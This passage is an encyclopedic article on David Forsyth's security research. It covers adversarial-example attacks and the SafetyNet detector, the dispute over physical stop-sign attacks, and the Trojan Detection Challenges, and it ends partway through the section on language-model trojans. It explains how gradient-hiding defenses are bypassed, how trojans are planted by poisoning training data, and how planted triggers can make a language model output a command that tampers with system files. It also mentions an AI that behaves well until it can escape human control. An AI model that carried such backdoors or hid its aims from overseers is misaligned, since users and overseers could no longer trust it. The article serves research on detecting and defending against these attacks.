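# David Forsyth on adversarial examples, trojans and red-teaming language models

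## Forsyth's background and the SafetyNet defense of 2017

David Forsyth is a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC). His field is computer vision, which tries to get computers to interpret images. Since 2017 he has also co-written a smaller body of work on how trained models fail when deliberately attacked. This work began with doctored images and later expanded to trojans and red teaming. Trojans are hidden behaviors that someone plants in a model and that stay dormant until a particular input pattern, the trigger, appears. Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its failures before others do.

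Forsyth comes from Cape Town. He took two degrees in electrical engineering at the University of the Witwatersrand and a doctorate at Oxford, then taught at the University of Iowa for three years and at Berkeley for ten, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *David A. Forsyth*. He has held the Fulton Watson Copp chair at UIUC since 2014 and wrote a widely used textbook with Jean Ponce, according to *Dr. David Forsyth*, a profile from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. His research covers the true color of objects under colored light, the tracking of human bodies in video, and the links between pictures and the words near them. In *For David Forsyth, "Vision is more interesting than anything else"* (Wranovics, 2025), he says of this range, "I don't really specialize, I kind of roam around and do things." His teaching includes a course on engineering autonomous vehicles, according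 to Illinois ECE's *David Forsyth*.

In 2024 he won the Mark Everingham Prize for service to the field's conferences and journals, as Adams (2024) reported in *CS professor David Forsyth wins Mark Everingham Prize*. He and Michal Irani both received the Distinguished Researcher Award in 2025, according to PAMI-TC's *PAMI Distinguished Researcher Award*. Forsyth was the first person to win both prizes.

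### Adversarial examples

A classifier is a model that gives one label to a whole image. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give the wrong output. The alteration is called the perturbation, and in a photograph it can be too faint for a person to see. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after each pixel was changed by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

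Finding such a change takes little work if the attacker can see inside the model. In training, an algorithm measures the network's error with a cost function and adjusts the network's weights to bring the cost down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to push the cost up. The gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most changes the output, shows for each pixel whether to brighten or darken it. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

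$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, *θ* the network's weights and *J* the loss. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction at each pixel, so every pixel's value moves up or down by *ε*.

Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. A simple model might multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and each input moves by 0.007 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically shift the total by about 0.03.

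Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to the same attack because they, too, behave almost linearly. Later evidence suggests that this is not the full explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear along the fast-sign direction than along random ones. The method still works, and with a much larger *ε* of 0.25 it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

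Adversarial examples also transfer between networks, so an image made to fool one often fools another with a different design. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this by proposing that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that hurts one hurts the others. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the boundaries at which different models switch from one label to another, and found them close together in every sort of direction, including harmless ones. They also constructed cases in which transfer fails, but it happens often enough that an attacker can use a substitute model's gradient instead of the target's.

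All of this concerns classifiers. An object detector instead finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each and labels each box. SafetyNet, Forsyth's first paper on defending against such attacks, protects classifiers, and the "detector" inside it looks for attacks rather than objects.

### How SafetyNet works

One response to adversarial examples is to train a network on them until it labels them correctly. In *SafetyNet*, first released in April 2017, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth doubted that this could work, because images have so many dimensions that it would take an unreasonable amount of training data. They chose instead to detect adversarial examples and refuse to label them. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues had already tried this by attaching a small detection subnetwork to the inner layers of a classifier. Lu and colleagues thought this detector was weak because it also had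 smooth gradients, so an attacker could follow the gradients of both networks at once and fool them together.

SafetyNet is based on the hypothesis that adversarial examples produce patterns of activity in a classifier's late layers that natural images do not. The units in those layers are ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Lu and colleagues argued that a large network divides the space of possible images into an enormous number of cells, most of which contain no training image. Nothing in training forces the network's values in those empty cells to stay small. Ordinary test images almost never land there either, so the network can score well and still have large values in empty cells close to every photograph. An attack pushes an image into one of these cells, crossing many cell boundaries on the way, and each crossing switches some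 unit on or off.

The defense first turns this activity into a code. It compares each unit's output with one or two fixed thresholds and keeps only the band into which the output falls, so that a layer becomes a string of binary or ternary digits. A support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel (RBF-SVM) then compares the new code **c** with codes **c**ᵢ stored from training:

$$f(\mathbf{c}) = \sum_{i}^{N} \alpha_i y_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{c}_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + b$$

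Each stored code has a label *yᵢ*, natural or adversarial, and a learned weight *αᵢ*; *b* is a constant. The exponential makes a stored code count only if the new one is close to it. With binary codes and *σ* = 1, a stored code that differs in two digits contributes 0.37 of its weight, and one that differs in twenty contributes 0.00005. If an attacker's image is far from any acceptable code, the detector's score therefore barely changes with the image, which leaves the attacker almost no gradient to follow. The thresholds reduce the gradient further, since a small change to the image usually changes no digits.

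The last part of SafetyNet checks the classifier's confidence. It divides the second-highest probability by the highest and rejects the image if the ratio is above 0.25 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, or above 0.5 for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. A classifier that gives 60% to "dog" and 15% to "cat" has a ratio of 0.25, exactly the CIFAR-10 limit. The check complements the SVM because an attack that barely moves an image over a boundary may leave the code looking normal, but it also leaves the classifier's confidence low. If the attacker keeps changing the image until the confidence is high, the code tends to look more abnormal.

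### What the tests found

Lu and colleagues distinguished two kinds of attack. A Type I attack ignores the defense and tries only to fool the classifier. A Type II attack tries to fool the classifier and evade the defense, which makes it an adaptive attack, one designed against a particular defense. Type II is the test that matters for security, and Lu and colleagues ran it on both SafetyNet and the detection subnetwork. The table gives the percentage of attack images that were misclassified and undetected, with the confidence check on for both defenses.

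| Type II attack | CIFAR-10, SafetyNet | CIFAR-10, subnetwork | ImageNet, SafetyNet | ImageNet, subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (changes few pixels) | 9.9 | 19.7 | 23.2 | 52.6 |
| L2 (keeps the total change small) | 7.3 | 11.6 | 15.1 | 26.7 |
| Fast sign | 3.4 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| DeepFool (steps just over the nearest boundary) | 8.3 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| DeepFool, forced outside the top five labels | not run | not run | 15.5 | 22.0 |

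SafetyNet does better in every row but one, though the SVM's contribution varies a good deal. Without the confidence check, DeepFool got 45.3% of its ImageNet images past SafetyNet and 100% past the subnetwork, so the check, a simple ratio of two probabilities, provided most of the protection in both defenses against that attack. The check also rejected 7.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 11.0% of clean ImageNet images, before counting any false alarms from the SVM.

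The low CIFAR-10 figures also need careful reading because they are percentages of all attack images, including those that never fooled the classifier. In the fast-sign attack on SafetyNet, about 75% of the images kept their correct label. That could mean that the defense is hard to beat or that the search for a way around it was weak, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell which.

Lu and colleagues also built SceneProof, an application meant to let someone prove that a photograph shows a real scene. It checks whether a picture matches a depth map from a consumer sensor, on the theory that convincing depth is hard to fake. With no attack, SceneProof accepted 9.7% of fake scenes as real. A Type II attack with full access to the system got 16.3% accepted, compared with 26.3% for the subnetwork.

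### The trouble with hiding gradients

SafetyNet was supposed to get much of its strength from denying the attacker a usable gradient. Lu and colleagues wrote that "this form of gradient obfuscation is quite robust", while acknowledging that hiding gradients had failed for other networks. About five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) had described this approach as a failed defense and used a thought experiment to explain why. If a classifier outputs only its top label and no probabilities, tiny changes to the image no longer change the output, so the gradient is gone. But every image that fooled the classifier before still fools it. The attacker can train a smooth copy of the classifier, find images that fool the copy and use them against the original.

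Lu and colleagues replied that SafetyNet resisted transferred attacks too. They also sketched a proof that imitating the code of a natural image is intractable, because the attacker must search a set of images that may consist of disconnected pieces. This proves less than it seems to, because attacks on ordinary, undefended networks are also non-convex problems with no guaranteed method of solution, and attackers routinely solve them with rough search.

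The next year, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at one major machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were broken, random or vanishingly small, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. One of their methods is relevant to SafetyNet. When a defense contains a step with no gradient, such as a threshold, they run the real step forwards and use a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient backwards. When Lu and colleagues attacked their own system on SceneProof, they smoothed the objective itself, and suspected that the attack failed because the smooth version matched the real one poorly. Athalye and colleagues found that smoothing in both directions was useless against one defense and many times weaker than their method against another. They did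 not test SafetyNet, so it is only an inference that their method would have beaten it.

The SceneProof results also hint that SafetyNet was hiding its gradients. Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of hidden gradients, and one is that attacks made without access to the model do better than attacks made with it. Against SafetyNet with one SVM, the full-access Type II attack got 3.7% of real scenes labelled fake without detection, while an attack transferred from a different network got 27.2%. An attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it, so the full-access search was probably getting stuck.

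In October 2018, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller attacked SafetyNet directly in *Stochastic Substitute Training*. They found no published code, so they rebuilt the defense on MNIST. Their classifier labeled 99.15% of test digits correctly. They sorted the outputs of one layer into four bands, trained an RBF-SVM on the result and kept the 0.25 confidence limit. Their attacker could submit images and see the classifier's raw scores and the SVM's output, but not the internal parameters. They trained substitutes for the classifier and the SVM on noisy copies of the digits, used the substitutes' gradients to generate candidate images, and tested each one on the rebuilt system. The attack evaded the whole defense for 98 of 100 images.

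This result shows that a detector with no gradient of its own can still be easy to imitate. It does not establish how often the attack would succeed against the original. Hashemi and colleagues had to guess how to set the thresholds, and a small network reading digits may be simpler to copy than the large ones that Lu and colleagues used on photographs. Their attacker also saw scores that a deployed system might withhold. But MNIST is generally easier to defend than CIFAR-10, so a near-total failure on MNIST is hard to dismiss. The attack did need more distortion against the defended model, averaging 3.37, compared with 1.57 when they used the same technique on an undefended MNIST model.

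The problem continued after the defenses of 2017 and 2018. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that defenses that inject random noise into a network often still seemed strong because they hid their gradients. By then, researchers had turned Athalye and colleagues' list of symptoms into a pass-or-fail test, but a defense could pass it and still hide its gradients.

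The SafetyNet paper illustrates why this work mattered outside the laboratory with a hypothetical on its first page, in which a small physical change reliably gets "a stop sign classified as a go faster sign". This was a stock example at the time, and OpenAI had used a version of it in February, so it is weak evidence of what Forsyth himself expected to happen on the roads. Three months after SafetyNet first appeared, he and Lu coauthored a paper that told readers not to worry about adversarial examples in autonomous vehicles, yet the August revision of SafetyNet kept the stop sign example.

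## The dispute over altered stop signs, 2017 to today

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera photographs the sign many times from different distances and angles. An attack on a single image doesn't account for these changes. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth asked whether a physical adversarial example, a real object that fools a model through a camera, could keep fooling the model as a car approached.

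### The July 2017 experiments

The group took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car window. They used 100 to attack YOLO, an object detector that lays a grid over the image and predicts boxes and labels for every cell in one pass. They also trained a classifier on German road signs and 150 of their own photographs, then attacked it using the remaining 30.

They altered the signs with three methods. The fast sign method changes the image in a single step. The iterative method takes 20 smaller steps and caps the total change to each pixel. L-BFGS, named after a standard optimization algorithm, searches for a small change that also produces a chosen wrong output. The group then printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Because the printed signs were so small, these distances correspond to a few meters on the road. The group ran YOLO on all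 the photographs, including those of signs designed to fool the classifier.

Their main measure was the destruction rate. To calculate it, they took the signs that the model recognized when clean but missed after digital alteration, printed and photographed the altered versions, and measured the share that the model then recognized. For the iterative attack on YOLO, the rate was 32% at 0.5 m and 86% at 1.5 m.

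A simpler comparison shows the same trend. At 0.5 m, YOLO found 65% of the clean signs and 29% of the altered ones, so it found altered signs 45% as often as clean ones. At 1.5 m, it found 28% and 27%, which raises the ratio to 96%. The ratio rose because YOLO found far fewer clean signs at the greater distance, while its detection rate for altered signs barely changed. When a detector already misses 72% of clean signs, an attack has few detections left to prevent. The destruction rate is less affected by this problem because it excludes signs that the model misses even without the alteration.

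One attack, the fast sign attack on the classifier, worked better from further away. Detection of the altered signs relative to clean ones fell from 70% at 0.5 m to 23% at 1.5 m. Lu and colleagues thought that this attack produced coarser patterns, which a camera can pick up from a greater distance. The result is weak evidence on its own, because the test used only 30 signs and the 23% comes from about two detections of altered signs against nine of clean ones. But it suggests that distance weakens fine patterns rather than attacks in general.

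For the drive-by test, the group fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windshield, running YOLO on two frames a second. In one case YOLO mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and got the rest right. Lu and colleagues attributed even this to low resolution and ordinary error. They proposed that a rolling majority vote could protect a car, which would act on what YOLO detected in most of the recent frames. They expected attacks to be weaker at a distance, so the vote would begin with many correct frames.

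The weakest part of the study was the attack. Each perturbation came from one photograph, and the method did not optimize it to work from other viewpoints. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was inefficient because it disturbed the whole output, including the box coordinates, instead of just the score for "stop sign". The experiments therefore showed that existing attacks worked poorly from other viewpoints, which is a much smaller claim than the title makes. The paper's conclusion that "we might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances" is closer to the evidence. Lu and colleagues left open whether someone could build a pattern that works from most viewpoints. If nobody could, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

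### The replies of the same month

Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast sign method, told Quartz that in these results "the adversarial examples do clearly interfere" with the detector. The iterative attack cut detection at 0.5 m by more than half, which supports his view. Nicolas Papernot, a frequent coauthor of Goodfellow's, agreed and said a more sophisticated attacker would design a pattern to work at different angles.

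OpenAI did this within five days. In the announcement, Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, confirmed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile: enlarging one altered picture of a cat by a factor of 1.002 was enough to restore the correct label. The remedy was to include the changes of view in the attack. Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, replaced the usual goal, fooling the model on one image, with an average over many versions of it:

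$$\max_{\hat{x}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(\hat{x}))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat{x} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here *x* is the original image, *x̂* the altered one and *ŷ* the wrong label that the attacker wants. *T* is a range of transformations, such as zooms and rotations, and *t* is one drawn from it at random. At each step the algorithm draws a few transformations, computes the gradient for each and uses their average to adjust the pixels. No pixel may change by more than *ε*.

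Athalye and Sutskever compared the averaged attack with two simpler ones at zooms from 1x to 5x. An attack designed for the unzoomed image worked only at 1x. An attack designed for five fixed zoom levels worked at those five but failed in between. The averaged attack worked over the whole range, and printed versions still fooled the model when viewed through a phone camera.

This refuted the idea that changes of view alone protect a model. It did not settle the dispute over stop signs, because the target was a classifier given a picture of a cat, while the July paper was about a detector that has to find a sign in a street.

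According to Quartz, Forsyth said the work had examined a small question, whether straightforward adversarial examples would work on self-driving cars. "The correct conclusion is 'more research is needed,'" he said. That is much closer to the paper's final section than to its title.

### Classifiers and detectors

Also in July 2017, Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues released RP2, an attack on real road signs described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). It uses photographs of a real sign from many distances and angles, confines the perturbation to patches shaped like graffiti, and penalizes colors that a printer can't reproduce. One classifier labeled a stop sign with black and white stickers as "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames from a moving car.

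Fortune's *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self Driving Cars* (2017) quoted the group as saying that its attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars".

Forsyth and three coauthors replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the other group's images and videos. Faster R-CNN first proposes boxes that might contain something and then labels each one. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Forsyth's group published example frames and videos but no detection rates, because they considered the effects "so strong that there is no point in significance testing".

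Their explanation began with how the RP2 tests prepared the images. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each frame to the sign and resized the crop before passing it to the classifier. A distant sign and a near one then fill the same square, so this removes most of the effect of distance and much of the effect of angle. If so, the tests had not shown that the stickers still fool the classifier when distance and angle change.

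The classifiers also worked at a lower resolution than YOLO. Their images were 32 by 32 pixels, and nearly every pixel belonged to the sign, so an attacker might need to change only a few. Lu and colleagues calculated that each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels. YOLO also uses pixels outside the bounding box, so a sign's surroundings can help identify it.

Their main argument was that detectors place their boxes imprecisely. The standard measure divides the overlap between the predicted and true boxes by the total area they cover, and a common threshold for success is 0.5. At that threshold, a box of the right size passes even if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width. A pattern that fools a detector must therefore work wherever it falls within the box, as well as at every distance, angle and light level.

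Lu and colleagues presented all this only as a reason to expect detectors to be harder to fool. "We do not claim that detectors are necessarily immune to physical adversarial examples", they wrote. They claimed just that nobody had yet produced one that fooled a detector, and called the question one "of the first importance". They thanked Eykholt's group for sharing full-resolution videos and commenting on the draft.

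Eykholt and colleagues later tested the cropping argument by repeating their sticker attack with random crops that kept most of the sign in view. The classifiers gave the attacker's chosen label in 70% and 60% of cases, and some wrong label in 90% and 100%. Careful cropping had helped the attack produce the chosen label, but the stickers still fooled classifiers without it. The attack's failure against YOLO and Faster R-CNN must have had more to do with the detectors themselves, or with the stickers not being designed for them.

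### How researchers fooled detectors

Two months after the October paper, three of its four authors, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, fooled a detector themselves. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), does not list Forsyth as an author. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs, marked the sign's corners by hand in five frames from each, and projected a single pattern onto the sign in the training frames. An algorithm then adjusted the pattern in hundreds or thousands of tiny steps to lower Faster R-CNN's highest "stop sign" score in each frame, averaged across the frames.

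A faint change was enough to hide the sign in one image. Hiding it from many viewpoints took heavy alteration, and printing made the task harder. Two of the three printed designs fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The detector found the third and most extreme design in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for a real sign nearby. Its success depended on the setting. Faster R-CNN found a bright print of this design in only one of 35 frames against trees, but in 22 of 24 close-up frames against the sky. Small stickers mostly failed, and Lu and colleagues concluded that predicting boxes gives detectors a kind of natural defense.

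Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues announced the same month that stickers did work. In their *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), YOLO found the sign only when the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake safely. This is a problem for the majority vote proposed in July, which relied on the early, distant frames being correct.

The full study, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), changed RP2 in ways that answer nearly every point of the October argument. YOLO v2 predicts five boxes in each of 361 grid cells, and the new attack lowers the highest "stop sign" probability among all those boxes. The search places the sign at random positions and rotations, so the pattern can't depend on where the sign appears in the image. It also favors smooth patterns over pixelated ones, which extended the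 attack's range and fits the hint about coarse patterns in the July data.

The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector missed the sign. The poster covers the whole sign face, and the stickers are two rectangular bars.

| Attack and setting | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
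| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |

Eykholt and colleagues had now answered the October question by showing that physical patterns, even just stickers, can fool a detector. Some doubts about whether such attacks would work in practice remained. The group designed the patterns for YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN column shows how well they transfer. Outdoors, a majority vote across all the video's frames would have missed the sign with YOLO v2 but found it with Faster R-CNN. The videos also began only 30 feet from the sign, and the group had not tested a complete driving system.

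### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test on a production car by Harman, a car electronics company. The team generated about 1,500 altered speed limit signs, filtered them by showing them to a different classifier on a television screen, and printed a selection. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. These signs were the best candidates from a large batch, so the 40% rate is weak evidence of how well a typical attack works. Morgulis and colleagues cited the July 2017 paper as concluding that physical attacks "are not feasible", which fairly reflects its title but not its conclusion.

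Broader tests found a lower success rate. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four recent car models. They used three published attacks, including RP2, each designed on two different detectors. Of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, two succeeded in all three runs and 28 failed in all three, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models the attacks were not designed on. Both successes were among the six attacks on one car's stop sign recognition.

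Wang and colleagues suspected that memory was part of the reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. With such a memory, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could register it, while an attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once. If an attack works with probability *x* at each of *m* such moments, the chances are:

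$$P(\text{hide}) = x^m \qquad P(\text{create}) = 1-(1-x)^m$$

For *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time, while creating one succeeds 97% of the time. RP2's success rate against the detector it was designed for dropped from 56.8% to 6.6% under a fuller version of this calculation.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted every attack and the only car fooled by any attack had it. The calculation also counts an attack as failed if the car detects the sign at any point before passing it. RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 meters but lost most of its effect within 15 meters, which a car at 25 mph covers in about 1.3 seconds. Some attacks counted as failures might therefore still leave a car too little time to stop.

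These results support the practical side of the 2017 doubt, since most published attacks did not hide signs from most of the cars tested. They give less support to the reasons behind it, because some patterns do survive changes of view and the protection that Wang and colleagues identified works differently from a majority vote. A single detection is enough to register a sign, which makes this protection stronger than a majority vote against hidden signs but weaker against false ones. UC Irvine advertised "the low cost and ease of carrying out 'sticker attacks'" in its press release (2025), which was more alarming than the overall rate would suggest.

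False signs have since become the more serious threat. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but register as road signs to a detector. The patterns fooled the sign recognition systems of two commercial cars with a 97% success rate. This attack leaves real signs alone, so it differs from the one Forsyth and his coauthors doubted, but it weakens any general assurance that drivers need not worry.

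Research on defenses continued in 2026 with *AdROD*, in which a simulated car begins to brake once its detector has found a stop sign in three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. This rule is easier to satisfy than a majority vote, but a fast car has the sign in view for so few frames that one version of the defense may not activate in time.

Much of the field still studies classifiers, despite the October 2017 objection that nobody needs to classify closely cropped signs. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that attacks on classifiers still predominated. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), ordinary classifiers were correct in 6 of 16 cases when RP2 stickers were placed on a real speed limit sign, and defended classifiers were correct in 12,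 though the attack was not designed to defeat the defense. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tries to prove that no patch of a given size can change the label. An earlier method could prove this for at most 4.8% of test images, because a mask large enough to cover the patch often covers the digits too. Training the classifier on masked signs raised the figure to between 53.5% and 60.0%.

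Forsyth's recorded comments on the dispute are few. A sharper one, "make this nonsense stop", is attributed to him in UIUC course notes from 2021, but it is second-hand and unconfirmed. Without its context, it could refer to the attacks, the alarm about them or the models' mistakes.

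## The Trojan Detection Challenges of 2022 and 2023

Forsyth's later work on model security grew out of a collaboration with Mantas Mazeika, then at UIUC, and Dan Hendrycks, then at Berkeley. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, and Mazeika joined its staff in 2024, according to CAIS's *Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026).

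One of Forsyth's joint papers with Mazeika and Hendrycks is closer to his usual work on images and video. For *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), Mazeika, Tang and colleagues showed people about 61,000 short silent videos and asked which of 27 emotions each one evoked. They also had people rank nearly 27,000 videos by pleasantness, then trained models to predict both kinds of answer. They hoped that recommendation systems could eventually take account of viewers' wellbeing as well as watch time. Forsyth, Mazeika and Hendrycks also co-wrote a 2023 paper on trojans designed to be hard to detect and helped organize two competitions on finding trojans.

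### Why trojans are hard to find

A trojan is a weakness that someone deliberately puts in a model, unlike an adversarial example, which exploits a weakness the model already has. One way to plant a trojan is to poison the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen target label. A network trained on this data learns its normal task, but also learns to output the target label whenever the trigger appears. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so the network passes its tests. An attacker can also train the network privately and upload it to a site where people share models.

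The defender has the network but not the trigger. Trying every possible trigger is infeasible even for tiny images. A black-and-white patch of 5 by 5 pixels has about 34 million possible patterns and fits in 576 positions on an MNIST digit, which makes about 19 billion combinations. The defender can instead look for traces of the trojan in the network's weights, but the networks in the 2022 competition average about 7.5 megabytes each, or roughly two million weights, compared with 784 pixels in an MNIST digit.

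By 2022, published detectors often scored above 90% AUROC on standard trojans. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random trojaned network a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%. But the attackers in those tests had usually not tried to evade detection. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three coauthors proved that an attacker can sometimes plant a trojan that no efficient method can detect, assuming certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. Their strongest guarantee holds even against a defender who can read every weight, but it covers only simple kinds of network.

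That left a large gap between theory and practice. On the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) website, the organizers asked, "How hard is it to detect hidden functionality that is trying to stay hidden?" Their longer-term reason for asking was that a future AI system might behave well until it had enough power to escape human control, and they considered trojans the closest existing analogue. The analogy is loose because an attacker chooses a trojan's trigger and target, whereas nobody would have planted the future system's behavior.

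### The 2022 challenge

The competition ran from July to November 2022 as part of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, with a $50,000 prize pool from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes four tracks and a final round, for which the organizers trained 8,000 networks. These networks classified handwritten digits, small photographs or German road signs. The trigger was either a patch or a pattern blended over the whole image, and the organizers modified both attacks to make them harder to detect.

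In the detection track, entrants received 1,000 labeled networks, half of them trojaned, and then had to tell clean from trojaned networks in a test set. Two further tracks used only trojaned networks. Entrants had to identify the target label in one and the location and shape of the trigger patch in the other, which the organizers scored with the overlap measure used for bounding boxes in object detection. In the evasion track, entrants built 200 trojaned digit classifiers that had to respond to their triggers more than 97% of the time while escaping the organizers' detectors. For the final round, the organizers used one of the top three evasion methods to build 1,000 new networks, half of them trojaned, and asked entrants to identify the trojaned ones.

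The organizers compared entries with three well-known detectors. Neural Cleanse searches, for each label, for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign that label to every image, and treats an unusually small pattern as a sign of a trojan. ABS stimulates individual neurons to see whether any forces a particular output. MNTD trains a second model to recognize trojaned networks from their responses to a set of test inputs. The table compares the best of these baselines with the winning entries. In the evasion track, the baseline is the organizers' own hard-to-detect trojan, and a lower score is better.

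| Track | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Target label | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Trigger location | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Evasion | Highest AUROC of any detector | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| Final round | AUROC | 60.3% | 100% |

In the final round, the three baselines scored between 49.0% and 60.3% on the new networks, so published methods could barely detect these trojans. Two teams nevertheless separated the trojaned networks from the clean ones perfectly. One of them, entered as Di Tang, had also won the evasion track. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a trojan can evade every existing detector and still be easy to find with a new one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had reached a similar conclusion about defenses in 2018, when they broke several that had survived earlier attacks.

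A detector with an AUROC well below 50% is still useful, because reversing its scores turns 30% into 70%. The scoring rule for evasion did not account for this and rewarded entrants for pushing two of the detectors below 50%. Mazeika and colleagues found that the winning trojans were still harder to detect than their own after they allowed for the mistake.

The winning detectors were surprisingly simple. The Exness team calculated summary statistics for each layer's weights and trained basic regression models on them, which worked well on the digit and photograph networks. The IUB team fed the weights directly into a time series classifier and scored 100% in the final round. Mazeika and colleagues saw this as good news for defenders because it suggests that it may be hard to plant a trojan without leaving traces in the weights.

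That inference depends heavily on the setup. Entrants in the detection track had hundreds of labeled networks from the same source as the test networks, so a detector could learn how the organizers' method of planting trojans changed the weights. Somebody who downloads one model from the internet has no such collection. The networks were also small, and most winning teams used different methods for different kinds of network. The results don't contradict Goldwasser and her coauthors, because their proof that some undetectable trojans exist doesn't imply that competitors would find them within a few months.

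Finding the trigger was much harder than finding the trojan. An overlap of 28.4% is what two identical squares would have if one were shifted sideways by a little over half its width. The overlap might be low partly because some networks respond to several patterns, including ones that nobody planted. Mazeika and colleagues had trained their networks to ignore incorrect triggers, which should have reduced this problem, but it was much worse the next year.

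### Trojans in language models

NeurIPS (2023) listed 15 organizers for the second challenge, including Mazeika, Hendrycks, Forsyth and two researchers from CAIS. This time the targets were large language models. The challenge had a trojan track and a red-teaming track, each with separate contests for a smaller and a larger model. The trojan track drew 188 participants for its smaller model and 121 for its larger one, according to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023).

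The trojan track used two models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Each contained 1,000 trojans, in which both the trigger and the target were text. In one example, a harmless sentence about investing money made the model output a command that tampers with a computer's system files. There were 100 targets with ten triggers each. Entrants received all the targets, the triggers for 20 of them and the model as it was before the organizers planted the trojans. They had to find the remaining 800 triggers. They already knew that the model contained trojans, so the track tested a different skill from the main contest of 2022.

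Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, give the two scores that determined the ranking. Both use BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{Recall}(i) = \frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p \in P_i}\max_{s \in S_i}\text{BLEU}(s,p) \qquad \text{REASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\text{BLEU}(O_j,T_j)$$

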